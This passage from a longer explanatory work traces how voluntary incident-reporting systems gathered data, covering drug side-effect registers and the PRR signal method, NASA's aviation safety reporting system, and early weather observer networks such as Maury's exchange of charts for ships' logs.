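Smaller efforts aimed at particular groups also worked. In the 1990s few HIV specialists were reporting side effects, partly because they worried about their patients' confidentiality. In November 1997 the regulator gave them a form that did not identify the patient. They sent 207 reports in the next seven months, up from 112 in the previous seven. Reporting also rose in areas with a regional centre, where hospital specialists taught colleagues about the scheme, followed up their reports and shared the findings with them. The share of reports that concerned serious reactions or new drugs was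 at least as high in these areas as elsewhere.

### What a few thousand cards could show

The register was useful even while it was small. Benziodarone, a drug for angina, left the British market in 1964 after doctors reported jaundice in people taking it. Ibufenac, a painkiller for arthritis, followed in 1968 because of liver damage. Jaundice is easy to see and uncommon in people who are otherwise well, so a few reports about one new drug were enough to cause alarm.

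Contraceptive pills posed a harder problem because millions of women were taking them, and women who don't take them get blood clots too. British studies had shown by the late 1960s that the pill could cause clots, and the committee wanted to know whether some brands were more dangerous than others. Inman and the epidemiologist Martin Vessey, with colleagues in Sweden and Denmark, published an answer in the British Medical Journal in 1970. It reportedly drew on three or four thousand cards. The register as a whole had received about 15,000 by the end of 1969.

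They first counted the reports of clots for each brand. Market research gave them each brand's share of sales, which stood in for its share of users. If all brands were equally risky, a brand with market share *m* should account for the same share of the reports, so out of *T* reports the expected number was

*E* = *m* × *T*

They then compared the actual number with *E* and looked at how the ratio changed with the amount of oestrogen in the pill.

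As an invented example, suppose doctors sent 200 reports and high-oestrogen pills had 30% of the market. The expected number of reports for these pills is 60. If doctors actually sent 90, the ratio of actual to expected reports is 1.5. The other pills have 110 reports against an expected 140, a ratio of 0.79. The risk with high-oestrogen pills is then about 1.9 times the risk with the others (1.5 ÷ 0.79).

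Under-reporting does not distort this calculation as long as it affects all brands equally. If doctors report only one clot in ten for every brand, both ratios stay the same. The calculation could mislead if doctors are more suspicious of one brand than another and report its clots more often. However, the Swedish and Danish registers, which relied on different doctors in different markets, showed the same link between oestrogen dose and clots in the veins and lungs, so a quirk of British reporting is unlikely to have produced it.

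In December 1969, before the paper appeared, the committee warned doctors about oestrogen in contraceptives and advised them to prefer pills with no more than 50 micrograms. Doctors could use the committee's data to choose which pill to prescribe, though not to estimate an individual woman's chance of a clot.

The committee also employed part-time doctors in the field to follow up important reports. A report card had room for only a few lines, so the field doctor would visit the doctor who had sent it, go through the patient's notes and ask about other drugs and illnesses that might explain the reaction. In a separate study of women who had died of clots, field doctors started from death certificates and asked each woman's family doctor whether she had been taking the pill. This uncovered deaths that nobody had reported. The work was expensive, so the committee could do it only for questions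 it already knew to be important.

### Ten countries pool their reports

Several other countries had started registers after thalidomide. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to combine them because very rare reactions might appear only once or twice in each register. Jan Venulet, who ran the project for its first seven and a half years, described how it did so in *Drug Surveillance* (1994), the proceedings of a conference held by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

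The project opened in Alexandria, Virginia, on 7 February 1968 with 12 posts. Ten countries took part: Australia, Canada, Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten already had national centres collecting reports, so WHO did not have to persuade doctors to write them. The US government covered much of the start-up cost by providing offices, computers, advice and money for three years. The countries sent 24,719 reports during the two-year pilot phase.

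These reports were of little use together until a computer could recognise when two of them described the same symptom or substance. Doctors wrote in several languages and used different words for the same symptom, and companies sold the same substance under different names in different countries. The staff therefore built two dictionaries.

The dictionary of reactions had three levels. The lowest level contained the synonyms doctors used. Each synonym belonged to a "preferred term", and related preferred terms belonged to a broader "high-level term". The staff sorted the terms into groups by the part of the body affected. A term could belong to up to three groups, so a search for either skin problems or immune problems could find a reaction that involved both.

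Margaretha Helling-Borda, the project's pharmacist, designed the system for drug names, which linked each brand to its active ingredients. By the end of 1991 it contained about 24,500 brand names and 6,300 active substances. Like a CVE number, an entry in these dictionaries let users match records that different people had written for different purposes. Drug companies also adopted the terms for their own files, well beyond the countries that supplied reports.

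In return for their reports, the national centres received a list of every combination of drug and reaction that was new to the database, which the computer printed whenever a new batch of reports arrived. The computer also flagged drugs with a sudden increase in reports, and all reports of deaths, damage to unborn children and drug dependence. A centre that suspected a side effect could ask WHO to search every centre's reports. The database was at first closed to outsiders. Each centre contributed records it had already collected and received those of the other nine.

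Venulet lists six problems that the system flagged by 1974. In September 1972 it picked up fainting and dizziness after injections of heparin, which prevents clots, and in January 1973 the manufacturer went back to an older preservative. At the end of March 1973 it flagged jaundice from the antibiotic erythromycin estolate. The British regulator warned doctors about that drug in June 1973, according to the list in Hansard. WHO's signal may not have led to the warning, because British regulators normally acted on yellow cards and other evidence together. Venulet claims only that the centre did not lag behind the medical journals, except where doctors had sent their cases elsewhere, and that some of its signals supported suspicions that others already had.

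Eight more countries saw enough value in the exchange to join after the pilot ended and WHO moved the project to Geneva. In 1978 the project moved to Uppsala, Sweden, and the Swedish government paid the running costs. The database is now called VigiBase.

| Date | Reports | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| End of the two-year pilot | 24,719 | 10 |
| 1993 | Over 1 million | 36 |
| October 2014 | 10 million | – |
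| End of 2024 | Over 40 million | Over 160 |
| January 2026 | 44 million | 160 |

The 2014 figure comes from Reactions Weekly's *New milestone for VigiBase* (2014), the 2024 figure from the database profile *VigiBase* (2026), and the latest from *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025). In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) counted 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, or 39.5 million after removing duplicates. About 14% of all reports concern COVID-19 vaccines.

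At the conference where Venulet spoke, Sir William Asscher, a British kidney specialist, praised the database but warned against adding up reports from different countries. Skin reactions made up a far larger share of reports in Australia than elsewhere, while American and British doctors reported more heart problems. Asscher attributed this to differences in what doctors regard as a side effect. A drug sold mostly in Australia could therefore seem unusually likely to cause skin reactions.

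### Manufacturers' reports in the United States

US law requires drug companies to report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors report voluntarily. When a company learns of a suspected reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label, it has 15 days to tell the FDA. Companies must pass on reports from doctors, patients and even lawyers who are suing them. Most of the FDA's reports therefore arrive through manufacturers. British companies must also report, but the UK scheme relied far more on doctors. Between January 1970 and March 1980, yellow cards accounted for 73% of the reports the British regulator received.

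The American system had collected 26.3 million reports by the end of 2025. Panajotovikj and Mestres compared who wrote them, leaving out reports about COVID-19 vaccines.

| Database | Patients and other consumers | Physicians | Reports that give the patient's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (FAERS) | 53.4% | 25.0% | 53.8% |
| Japan (JADER) | 7.4% | 70.5% | 95.7% |
| WHO (VigiBase) | 41.2% | 39.7% | – |

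The legal duty brings in an enormous number of reports, but many lack basic details. A company has to forward a complaint even if the caller said little and cannot be reached again. Panajotovikj and Mestres also removed about 6 million duplicates from the American reports, 23% of the total, compared with 7% for VigiBase. One likely reason is that a patient, a doctor and a lawyer can each tell the company about the same case. In March 2026 the FDA combined its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products (Orr, 2026, *US FDA Combines Vaccine, Drug And Other AE Monitoring Databases*).

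### Finding a signal in millions of reports

Nobody can read millions of reports, and sales figures like those for the contraceptive pill are often unavailable. Analysts therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares a drug with the other drugs in the same database. They check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for that drug than of the reports for all the others.

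Here is an invented database of 100,000 reports.

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 30/1,000 = 3% of the reports on drug X and 990/99,000 = 1% of the reports on other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is one divided by the other:

PRR = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Chance could produce a high ratio when there are few reports, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. If *a* and *c* are the numbers of liver reports for drug X and for the other drugs, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the row totals, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the PRR is

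√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*c* − 1/*n*₂) = √(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/990 − 1/99,000) ≈ 0.183

Multiplying and dividing the PRR by e^(1.96 × 0.183), which is about 1.43, gives an interval from 2.1 to 4.3.

Panajotovikj and Mestres count a combination as a signal if the lower end of this interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports. Drug X meets both criteria. With only 3 liver reports out of 100, it would still have had a PRR of 3, but the interval would have started at 0.98 and it would have met neither. Other analysts use other cut-offs, and all of them are conventions for deciding which combinations to look at first.

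With this method, a report about one drug also helps people assess others. A report about an antibiotic or a sleeping pill, for example, adds to the background against which they judge drug X. A new register has no such background. In 1968 WHO could list drug-reaction combinations that were new to its database, but nearly every combination is new to a small database.

As with the contraceptive pills, general under-reporting cancels out. If doctors had reported every reaction in the table ten times as often, the PRR would still be 3. Uneven reporting, however, can push the PRR up or down. Suppose a television programme about drug X leads doctors to report twice as many of its liver injuries. The 30 reports become 60 out of 1,030, and the PRR rises from 3 to 5.8 although the drug is no more dangerous. If instead drug X also causes a well-known rash, and doctors send another 1,000 reports about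 it, liver injury makes up 30 of 2,000 reports and the PRR falls to 1.5. Duplicates can also distort the result, because five copies of one report meet the minimum of five.

A signal is therefore a reason to investigate. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects*, further analysis often finds no link between the drug and the reported reaction. Doctors have to consider the patient's illness, any other drugs the patient was taking and the timing of the reaction, and a planned study may be needed to determine whether the drug was the cause.

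### The missing reports

In 1980 the British government told Parliament that yellow cards covered an average of about 10% of suspected reactions, though the share varied very widely between drugs. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of the Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton published a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study counted reactions independently, for example from hospital records, and compared that count with the number that reached a reporting system. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%.

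The middle half of the estimates put the share of reactions that went unreported between 82% and 98%. Across that range, the number of cases implied by the same number of reports varies widely. Thirty reports would mean about 170 cases if 82% were missing, 500 if 94% were missing and 1,500 if 98% were missing. Doctors reported a somewhat larger share of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, but the median estimate in those studies was still that 85% went unreported.

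The number of people who took a drug is often uncertain too, as Metters's committee pointed out. A drug may have twice as many reports as its competitor simply because it has twice as many users, is newer, or has been in the newspapers.

A doctor who sees an old man have a heart attack is also unlikely to blame his painkillers. But for striking reactions that rarely happen without the drug, reports of even 6% of cases can be enough to reveal the problem if enough people use the drug. TSO lists 14 safety problems that yellow cards helped to identify between 1995 and 2003. They include seizures with bupropion, which people take to stop smoking, and sudden deaths with the antipsychotic sertindole. The deaths led to sertindole's withdrawal in 1998, but it returned in 2002 with stronger warnings.

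### Paying doctors or forcing them

In the 1980s, the British regulator's advisers rejected both paying doctors to report and making reporting compulsory, even though many reports were missing. Metters's committee rejected both again in 2004.

The argument against paying doctors to report was that a large fee might bring in a flood of trivial reports, while a small one "would not be a spur to reporting" and would be disproportionately expensive to administer. Several organisations the committee consulted added that doctors have a professional duty to report and should not need to be paid for it.

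Evidence from Sweden soon cast doubt on part of this. In 2006 Martin Bäckström and Tom Mjörndal described a six-month trial in which health workers in one area received two lottery tickets for each report. Reports rose by 59% compared with the same months of the previous year, with no similar rise in a comparison area. So a very small reward can increase reporting. The trial was too short to show whether the effect would last once the novelty wore off, and a count of reports does not show how many gave the regulator new information. The trial also did not test the warning about large fees.

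The committee had two arguments against requiring doctors to report. Countries with such a law did not have clearly higher reporting rates than other countries. The law would also be almost impossible to enforce, because a doctor who had failed to report a suspicion could always say he had never had one.

The comparison between countries is weak evidence, since a government may pass such a law because its doctors report too little. The evidence from Sweden is stronger. Swedish doctors had been legally obliged to report serious reactions since the 1970s, but when Bäckström and colleagues checked hospital records in the north of the country in 2004, they found that 86% of the serious suspected reactions they looked for had gone unreported. The lottery tickets therefore led to many more reports from people the law already covered. This supports the committee's view that a legal duty on individual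 doctors achieves little if nobody can check whether they obey it.

A duty to report is easier to enforce against an organisation that keeps records, because an inspector can compare a drug company's complaint files with the reports it sent to the regulator. Canada has applied this idea to hospitals, which since December 2019 have had to report serious reactions within 30 days of documenting them. The duty depends on what the hospital has documented rather than what a doctor privately suspected, but this also gives a badly run hospital a reason to document less.

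Teaching can raise reporting without payments or legal requirements. In a trial in northern Portugal, Adolfo Figueiras and colleagues (2006) randomly chose groups of doctors to receive short sessions on how and why to report. These doctors then reported about ten times as often as the others, but their starting rate was very low and the effect faded over the following months. Metters's committee had drawn a similar conclusion from the British regional centres, where staff had to repeat the teaching for each new generation of doctors.

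The committee's most important proposal was to let patients report directly. Dentists had been able to report from the beginning, coroners since 1969 and hospital pharmacists since 1997. Some specialists objected that patients would send in minor complaints, repeat what their doctors had already reported or take part in organised campaigns. The committee decided to keep patients' reports separate at first and to test several ways of collecting them. The UK began accepting them in 2005. Patients have a stronger reason to report than their doctors do, because the harm happened to them. Patients and other consumers now send slightly more of VigiBase's reports than physicians do.

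## Why did pilots report their own mistakes to NASA?

Between 15 April and 14 July 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others sent NASA, the US space agency, 1,464 reports about hazards and mistakes in American aviation. A year earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, had asked for the same kind of report and promised not to punish the people who sent them, but it received few. Pilots who wrote to the FAA were admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, whereas British doctors had sent their Yellow Cards to a committee with no power over doctors' licences.

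### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether the nuclear industry should copy the aviation scheme, reports that United also told the FAA. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, writes that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. NASA (2026) recalls in an anniversary newsletter that no system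 existed for passing such a warning to other airlines' pilots.

### The FAA's own programme

The FAA began its Aviation Safety Reporting Program on 30 April 1975 and published the terms in a circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975). If anyone involved in breaking a rule reported it in writing within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Reports went to the FAA itself, which would protect a reporter's identity only on written request, and then "to the fullest extent permitted by law".

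From 1968 to 1971, before NASA's program began, the FAA collected reports of near collisions and offered immunity to the people who sent them. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports fell dramatically after the FAA withdrew the immunity. Many who had taken part also believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data. Finlayson and Ims describe the response as apathetic from the start, because pilots lacked confidence in the promise of immunity.

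The pilots' union was also sceptical of the 1975 programme. It wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to an official FAA chronology quoted in a blog post, Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). On 15 August 1975, less than four months after the programme began, the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to take over. The reason was fear that the FAA's programme "would not provide genuine immunity", according to another extract from the chronology in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

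### What changed when NASA took over

NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its Ames Research Center in California already employed scientists who studied human error in flying. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened there on 15 April 1976, with most of the funding from the FAA. The FAA's second circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), contains the revised rules.

| | FAA programme, 1975 | NASA system, 1976 |
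|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | FAA | NASA |
| Anonymity | On request, as far as the law permits | Automatic, normally within 48 hours |
| Who escapes discipline | Everyone involved | Everyone involved |
| Deadline | 5 days | 5 days, or 15 if the reporter first sends NASA a short notice |
| Accidents and crimes | No waiver | No waiver, and NASA passes the report on |
| Recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | No waiver | No waiver, but the FAA may not use the report as evidence |
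| Proof of filing | None | Stamped receipt |

The waiver hardly changed, so it cannot by itself explain why people began to report. The size of the increase is uncertain. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) gives a figure of 1,464 reports, an average of 113 a week. Neither it nor the FAA's two circulars gives a total for the FAA's programme. Finlayson and Ims say only that the programme received very few reports. Eisenbraun repeats a claim from congressional hearings in 1979 that the volume rose about tenfold under NASA, which would mean the FAA had been receiving about 11 reports a week. Aviation groups were defending the NASA system at those hearings, so the tenfold figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

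The early reports suggest that people trusted NASA more than the FAA. Controllers, many of whom worked for the FAA, sent 34% of the reports. About 99% of reporters gave their names, which Billings and colleagues took as a sign that reporters were not worried about exposure. However, people who wanted protection from penalties had to identify themselves, because they needed a receipt and NASA could send one only to someone who had given an address.

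Several other things changed at about the same time. The FAA asked the main organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners for their support, and they agreed to recommend the system to their members once the FAA had made some small changes, such as keeping the names of individual airlines out of the database. An advisory committee drawn from the industry helped to design the system, and the FAA's *NASA Reporting* calls this involvement a major factor in its success. The launch publicity probably helped too, since by the end of the first three months reports had fallen to about 100 a week, slightly below the average for the whole period. From August 1975, anyone who distrusted the FAA could also wait and report to NASA instead, which would have reduced the "before" figure.

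The comparison shows that the regulator's offer of immunity was not enough, and that the 1976 arrangements as a whole worked much better. It cannot show how much of the increase came from NASA's independence rather than from automatic anonymity, easier rules or the organisations' support. These causes also overlap, because the organisations had opposed the first programme largely out of distrust. That distrust is well documented from before the transfer and remains the most convincing explanation for the first programme's failure.

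### From form to alert

The 1976 form had a tear-off strip at the top for the reporter's name, address and telephone number. The section below had boxes for facts such as the weather and aircraft type, and space to describe what happened and why.

A NASA lawyer with aviation experience reads each report first. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name attached. In the first three months, NASA forwarded 12 reports of accidents and none of crimes.

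The other reports go to analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers. If an account is unclear, the analyst calls the reporter, which is why the form asks for a name even though NASA does not intend to keep it. Eisenbraun found that about 16% of reports needed a call, and that the analysts reached about 70% of those people.

The analyst then removes the strip and deletes the names of people and companies from the report. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed the system in the 1990s, writes that the envelope also contained two blank forms, a letter of thanks and the latest issue of *Callback*, a newsletter of lessons from other people's reports. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they never saw any results.

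Under the 1976 rules, NASA also kept a list without names, showing the date, time, place and type of each incident, for 45 days. The FAA could ask whether anyone had reported an incident it was investigating. It asked 169 times in the first three months, and NASA had a matching report in 16 cases.

Next, the analyst writes a summary and codes the factors that contributed to the incident and those that stopped it from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks the work before it goes into the database. The analysts may not contact anyone else to confirm the story.

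If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport manager. It sent 130 alerts in the first three months and had received 108 replies by mid-August. In 51 cases the recipients had fixed the problem, started to fix it or promised to, and in 19 they were already working on it when the alert arrived. In 15 they found no problem. Most of the other alerts were still under investigation or contained too little correct information to act on.

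On a moonless night near Las Vegas, a controller told a pilot navigating by sight which direction to fly and allowed a descent to 3,500 feet. Worried about the mountains, the pilot had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had already reported a similar instruction there. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. As with the two crews approaching Dulles, the second report showed that the problem was more than one person's mistake.

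### What a reporter gains

Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. The FAA made this a regulation in 1979, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Second, a reporter can escape a penalty even when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. Reynard lists four conditions for this:

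- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days.

The FAA may still record that the person broke a rule, but it does not fine them or suspend their licence. The stamped strip proves that they filed a report, and avoiding the penalties is a personal benefit of reporting.

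This second protection was much broader until 1979. One report protected everyone involved in an incident, however many times they had broken the rules before. In March 1979, the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish this protection. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

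The system's defenders replied that it rarely blocked the FAA's cases. NASA's staff examined about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175, or about 5%. The chairman of the congressional committee added that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45 days. After objections from pilots, controllers and Congress, Bond accepted the narrower protection, which began in July 1979.

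After the change, reports kept arriving at about the same rate. NASA had been receiving more than 5,000 a year, and Finlayson and Ims give an average of about 100 a week in early 1983. This suggests that the broader waiver was less important than its defenders had thought. However, two pilots who made a mistake together now each had to file a report to protect themselves, so the number of reports could have held steady even if NASA learned of fewer incidents. Eisenbraun had warned of this in 1980. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without any relief from penalties, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence. The FAA has never tested whether a system could succeed without such relief, because it kept the narrower waiver.

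### What the reports cannot measure

NASA's intake has grown about eighteenfold since the first three months. The 1996 figure comes from NASA's newsletter for the system's 20th anniversary.

| Period | Reports per month |
|---|---|
| April to July 1976 | About 490 |
| Early 1983 | About 430 |
| March 1996 | 2,568 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million in all. The number of urgent alerts has not grown as fast. In 1976 NASA sent one alert for every 11 reports, but in February 2026 it sent 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. Many reports probably describe hazards NASA already knows about, or human errors that no single repair would prevent, but they are still useful for training and research.

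As with doctors' reports of side effects, researchers cannot tell from the number of reports how often a mistake happens. The mix of people reporting also changes. Controllers sent 34% of the reports in 1976 but only 3% in February 2026, and a researcher who overlooked this might conclude that controllers' problems had almost disappeared.

The protection for reporters also biases the reports. A pilot who may have broken a rule has a stronger reason to file than one who noticed a confusing runway sign, so violations probably make up too large a share of the reports. A pilot who broke a rule deliberately also has a reason to describe it as an accident. NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

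The FAA's separate count of near collisions shows how misleading such figures can be. After the government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA often cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. According to Moore's *Aviation Safety* (1987), a consumer group then found that many reports had never reached the FAA's database. The FAA raised its total for 1984 from 299 to 589, which turned the apparent fall into a rise.

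Even the corrected figures depended on pilots' judgement, because the FAA accepted reports regardless of how far apart the aircraft had been. Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985, yet that year had the second-lowest number of actual mid-air collisions in two decades. In *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), the GAO, Congress's audit office, called the reports a limited guide to overall safety.

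Finlayson and Ims still recommended that the nuclear industry adopt the main features of NASA's system, including an independent body to receive reports. They expected anonymity to be harder to protect there. Tens of thousands of flights crossed the United States every day, but the country had only 75 working nuclear plants, and the same operators worked at each one day after day. A colleague or manager could often guess who had written a report even with the name removed. The problem could be worse for SAFE, a proposal to adapt NASA's system for AI companies, because so few companies develop the most advanced AI.

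## How did early weather networks find their first observers?

The founders of the early weather networks needed people to take readings several times a day for years, even though one station's readings could not show what weather was on its way. Unlike pilots who report their mistakes, these observers did not need protection, because nobody gets into trouble for recording the weather.

### Free instruments from Mannheim

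In September 1780, Karl Theodor, ruler of the Palatinate and Bavaria, founded a weather society, the Societas Meteorologica Palatina, at the academy of sciences in Mannheim. Many scholars then believed that the moon raised tides in the air as it does in the sea. They expected a long series of readings from many places to make the weather predictable, which would help farmers.

Winkler (2023), in *The early meteorological network of the Societas Meteorologica Palatina (1781–1792)*, describes how the society's secretary, the court chaplain Johann Jakob Hemmer, learned from the failure of a network of 16 stations that the neighboring state of Baden had planned in 1779. Baden's glassblower took so long over the instruments that the project collapsed, so Hemmer brought him to Mannheim and supervised him. Karl Theodor paid for each station's barometer, two thermometers and hygrometer, which measures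 humidity. Hemmer sent barometers and thermometers in duplicate because so many broke on the way. He asked observers to read the instruments at 7 am, 2 pm and 9 pm and record the results in printed tables.

Hemmer chose mainly monasteries, universities and academies, where a colleague could take over if the observer died. *Unlocking weather observations from the Societas Meteorologica Palatina (1781–1792)* (Pappert, Brugnara and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this choice contributed to the network's success. Observers also became external members of the Mannheim academy, and the society published their readings in yearly volumes.

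The society invited 57 stations, and about 20 sent readings in the first year. It eventually printed data from 39 stations according to Winkler, or 37 according to Pappert and colleagues. Some of the others had received only broken instruments. The physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg in Göttingen agreed to take part and was keen to get a hygrometer, which he needed for his lectures, but he later urged a colleague to make the observations instead. Because Hemmer gave the instruments away in advance, he could not withhold them from people who changed their minds.

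Each new station also added pages to the yearly volumes, which made them considerably more expensive to print. The first volume cost 1,285 gulden and the third 1,943, but after salaries the academy had only about 1,500 a year for printing. It never asked the other participants to share the cost, and later volumes left out some stations or gave only averages.

Hemmer had made sure that stations could continue if an observer died, but nobody adequately replaced Hemmer himself when he died in 1790. French troops then reached the Rhine, which cut off much of the academy's income, and the last volume appeared in 1795. By then it was clear that the moon had very little effect on air pressure. Many stations kept observing with the instruments they had, but nobody collected their results.

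The most valuable uses of the data came later. Alexander von Humboldt drew on them in 1817 for the first map of lines of equal temperature, and in 1826 Heinrich Brandes used them to map the weather of a day in 1783. The original observers had worked for years without getting a forecast or any other practical product in return.

### Charts in exchange for logs

Lieutenant Matthew Fontaine Maury took charge of the US Navy's Depot of Charts and Instruments in 1842. That year the Navy asked American merchant captains to send him their observations. Very few did. Maury's *Explanations and Sailing Directions to Accompany the Wind and Current Charts* (1854) reprints a Royal Society report which found that captains paid little attention to the request for some years.

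Maury had meanwhile found a store of old naval logbooks. His staff extracted the winds and currents each ship had met, and in 1847 he published a first chart of the North Atlantic. The logbooks were far from ideal seed data because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, most of them covered voyages to South America or the Mediterranean, while American merchants were more interested in northern Europe and China. But they were enough for Maury to find a shorter route to Rio de Janeiro.

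Ships bound for Rio used to sail east almost to the Cape Verde Islands, off Africa, and then turn back towards Brazil, nearly crossing the Atlantic twice. Maury's chart showed enough wind for a more direct course. A Captain Jackson tried it in the *W.H.D.C. Wright* with a cargo of flour and reached Rio in February 1848. The trip from Virginia took him 38 days, compared with an average of about 55, and the return trip took 37.

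Maury gave captains free charts and blank forms called abstract logs. In return, the captains were to record the winds, currents and weather of each voyage on the forms. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, quotes a warning printed on some of them: "Vessels that fail to return abstracts will forfeit their claims to the charts."

| Date | What Maury's office offered | What merchant captains did |
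|---|---|---|
| 1842 | Instructions and a request | Sent almost nothing |
| 1847–48 | Charts made from old naval logs | Began to test the new routes |
| 1851 | Updated charts for those who returned logs | Kept logs on more than 1,000 ships |
| 1861 | Nothing, as publication had stopped | Stopped keeping the logs |

The figure for 1851 comes from a letter Maury wrote that November. The U.S. Naval Institute says that no merchant captain replied to the original request until 1851, which is hard to reconcile with a thousand participants by the end of that year. Maury's letter and the Royal Society's report were written much closer to the events. The end of the exchange is also harder to interpret than the table suggests, because Maury left to join the Confederate Navy when the Civil War began, and the war disrupted both shipping and his office.

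Captains had to do little in exchange for the charts. Ships' officers already wrote down the wind and weather, so most of the work was copying. If this took ten minutes a day, it would have taken just over six hours on a 38-day passage to Rio, and the chart might save 17 days at sea. Maury also accepted modest records. One captain apologised in 1852 that few vessels from Norfolk, Virginia, carried a barometer or thermometer, but he still sent in his wind directions because he had signed the agreement. Maury's 1858 edition includes a short form for the minimum that a merchant captain had to supply to qualify for charts, and a much longer one for warships and anyone else willing to fill it in.

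In the model of a closed exchange, the old naval logs took the place of the first members. A chart made entirely from these logs was already worth more to a captain than the trouble of keeping a record, so he had reason to join even if no other captain had. He could not get the same information elsewhere, because the logs were in a government office in Washington. The raw logs would have been of little use to him anyway, and Maury's staff had to spend years turning them into a chart before the exchange could begin.

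New logs then improved the charts, and wanting the next edition gave captains a reason to keep contributing. Lichtenberg, by contrast, would have had his hygrometer whether or not he ever sent a reading. Companies that offer free use of an AI model in return for conversation data make a trade like Maury's.

Maury seems to have overstated the benefits of his charts. He wrote that ships without them took over 180 days on average to reach California, while ships with them had done it in 107, 97, 96, 91 and even 90. This compares an average with some of the fastest voyages. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes much of the improvement to faster ships and to the gold rush, which made speed more valuable. Captains kept returning their logs, which is better evidence that they found the charts useful.

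### The Brussels conference

In November 1851 the British government invited the United States to adopt the methods that its Royal Engineers used at 19 overseas weather stations. Maury replied that several hundred American observatories already had methods of their own, and that changing only the US government's methods would cause confusion. He proposed a conference to agree on one system for every country, on land and at sea.

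The land half of the proposal failed before the conference met. Russia, Austria, Bavaria and Belgium were reluctant to change systems that had made some of their scientists famous, and the Royal Society saw no practical advantage in pressing them, so Maury dropped that half. There was much less to give up at sea, because record-keeping had been left to individual captains and countries (Braun, 2000, *Scientific vision, a passion for observation, and the impetus for change*).

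The conference ran from 23 August to 8 September 1853. Google Arts & Culture counts twelve delegates from ten countries, including Britain, France, Russia and the United States. They agreed on a standard log with fixed columns and hours of observation. They let observers keep familiar units, and recommended thermometers with two scales, one national and one centigrade. Six more countries joined the following year, according to Hydro International's *'As it Was'*.

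Even with a standard form, two careful captains could have recorded the same day differently without further guidance. Captains had to log the prevailing wind for each eight-hour period, and a French naval officer translating the instructions asked Maury what to enter after four hours of north wind and four of south. Maury told him to enter the stronger wind and explain in the remarks.

### The Smithsonian's volunteers

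Joseph Henry, the first head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, wanted to find out how storms crossed North America, so he sent out a circular with detailed instructions. The Smithsonian counts 150 volunteers, including farmers, teachers, doctors and soldiers at distant forts. It dates their recruitment to 1847, although the network only began regular work in 1849. Later counts are less reliable. America Comes Alive's *How the Weather Bureau Came About* gives 500 stations by 1860, while University at Albany's *A Brief History of Joseph Henry* claims 600 within two years. The figure of 500 fits better with a start of 150.

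Henry gave observers standard forms, and some of them instruments, but he had nothing like Maury's charts to offer. Volunteers could take part in a national scientific project, and many were already interested in the weather as farmers or doctors. Their letters show that they also hoped for practical results, while Henry cared more about the theory of storms.

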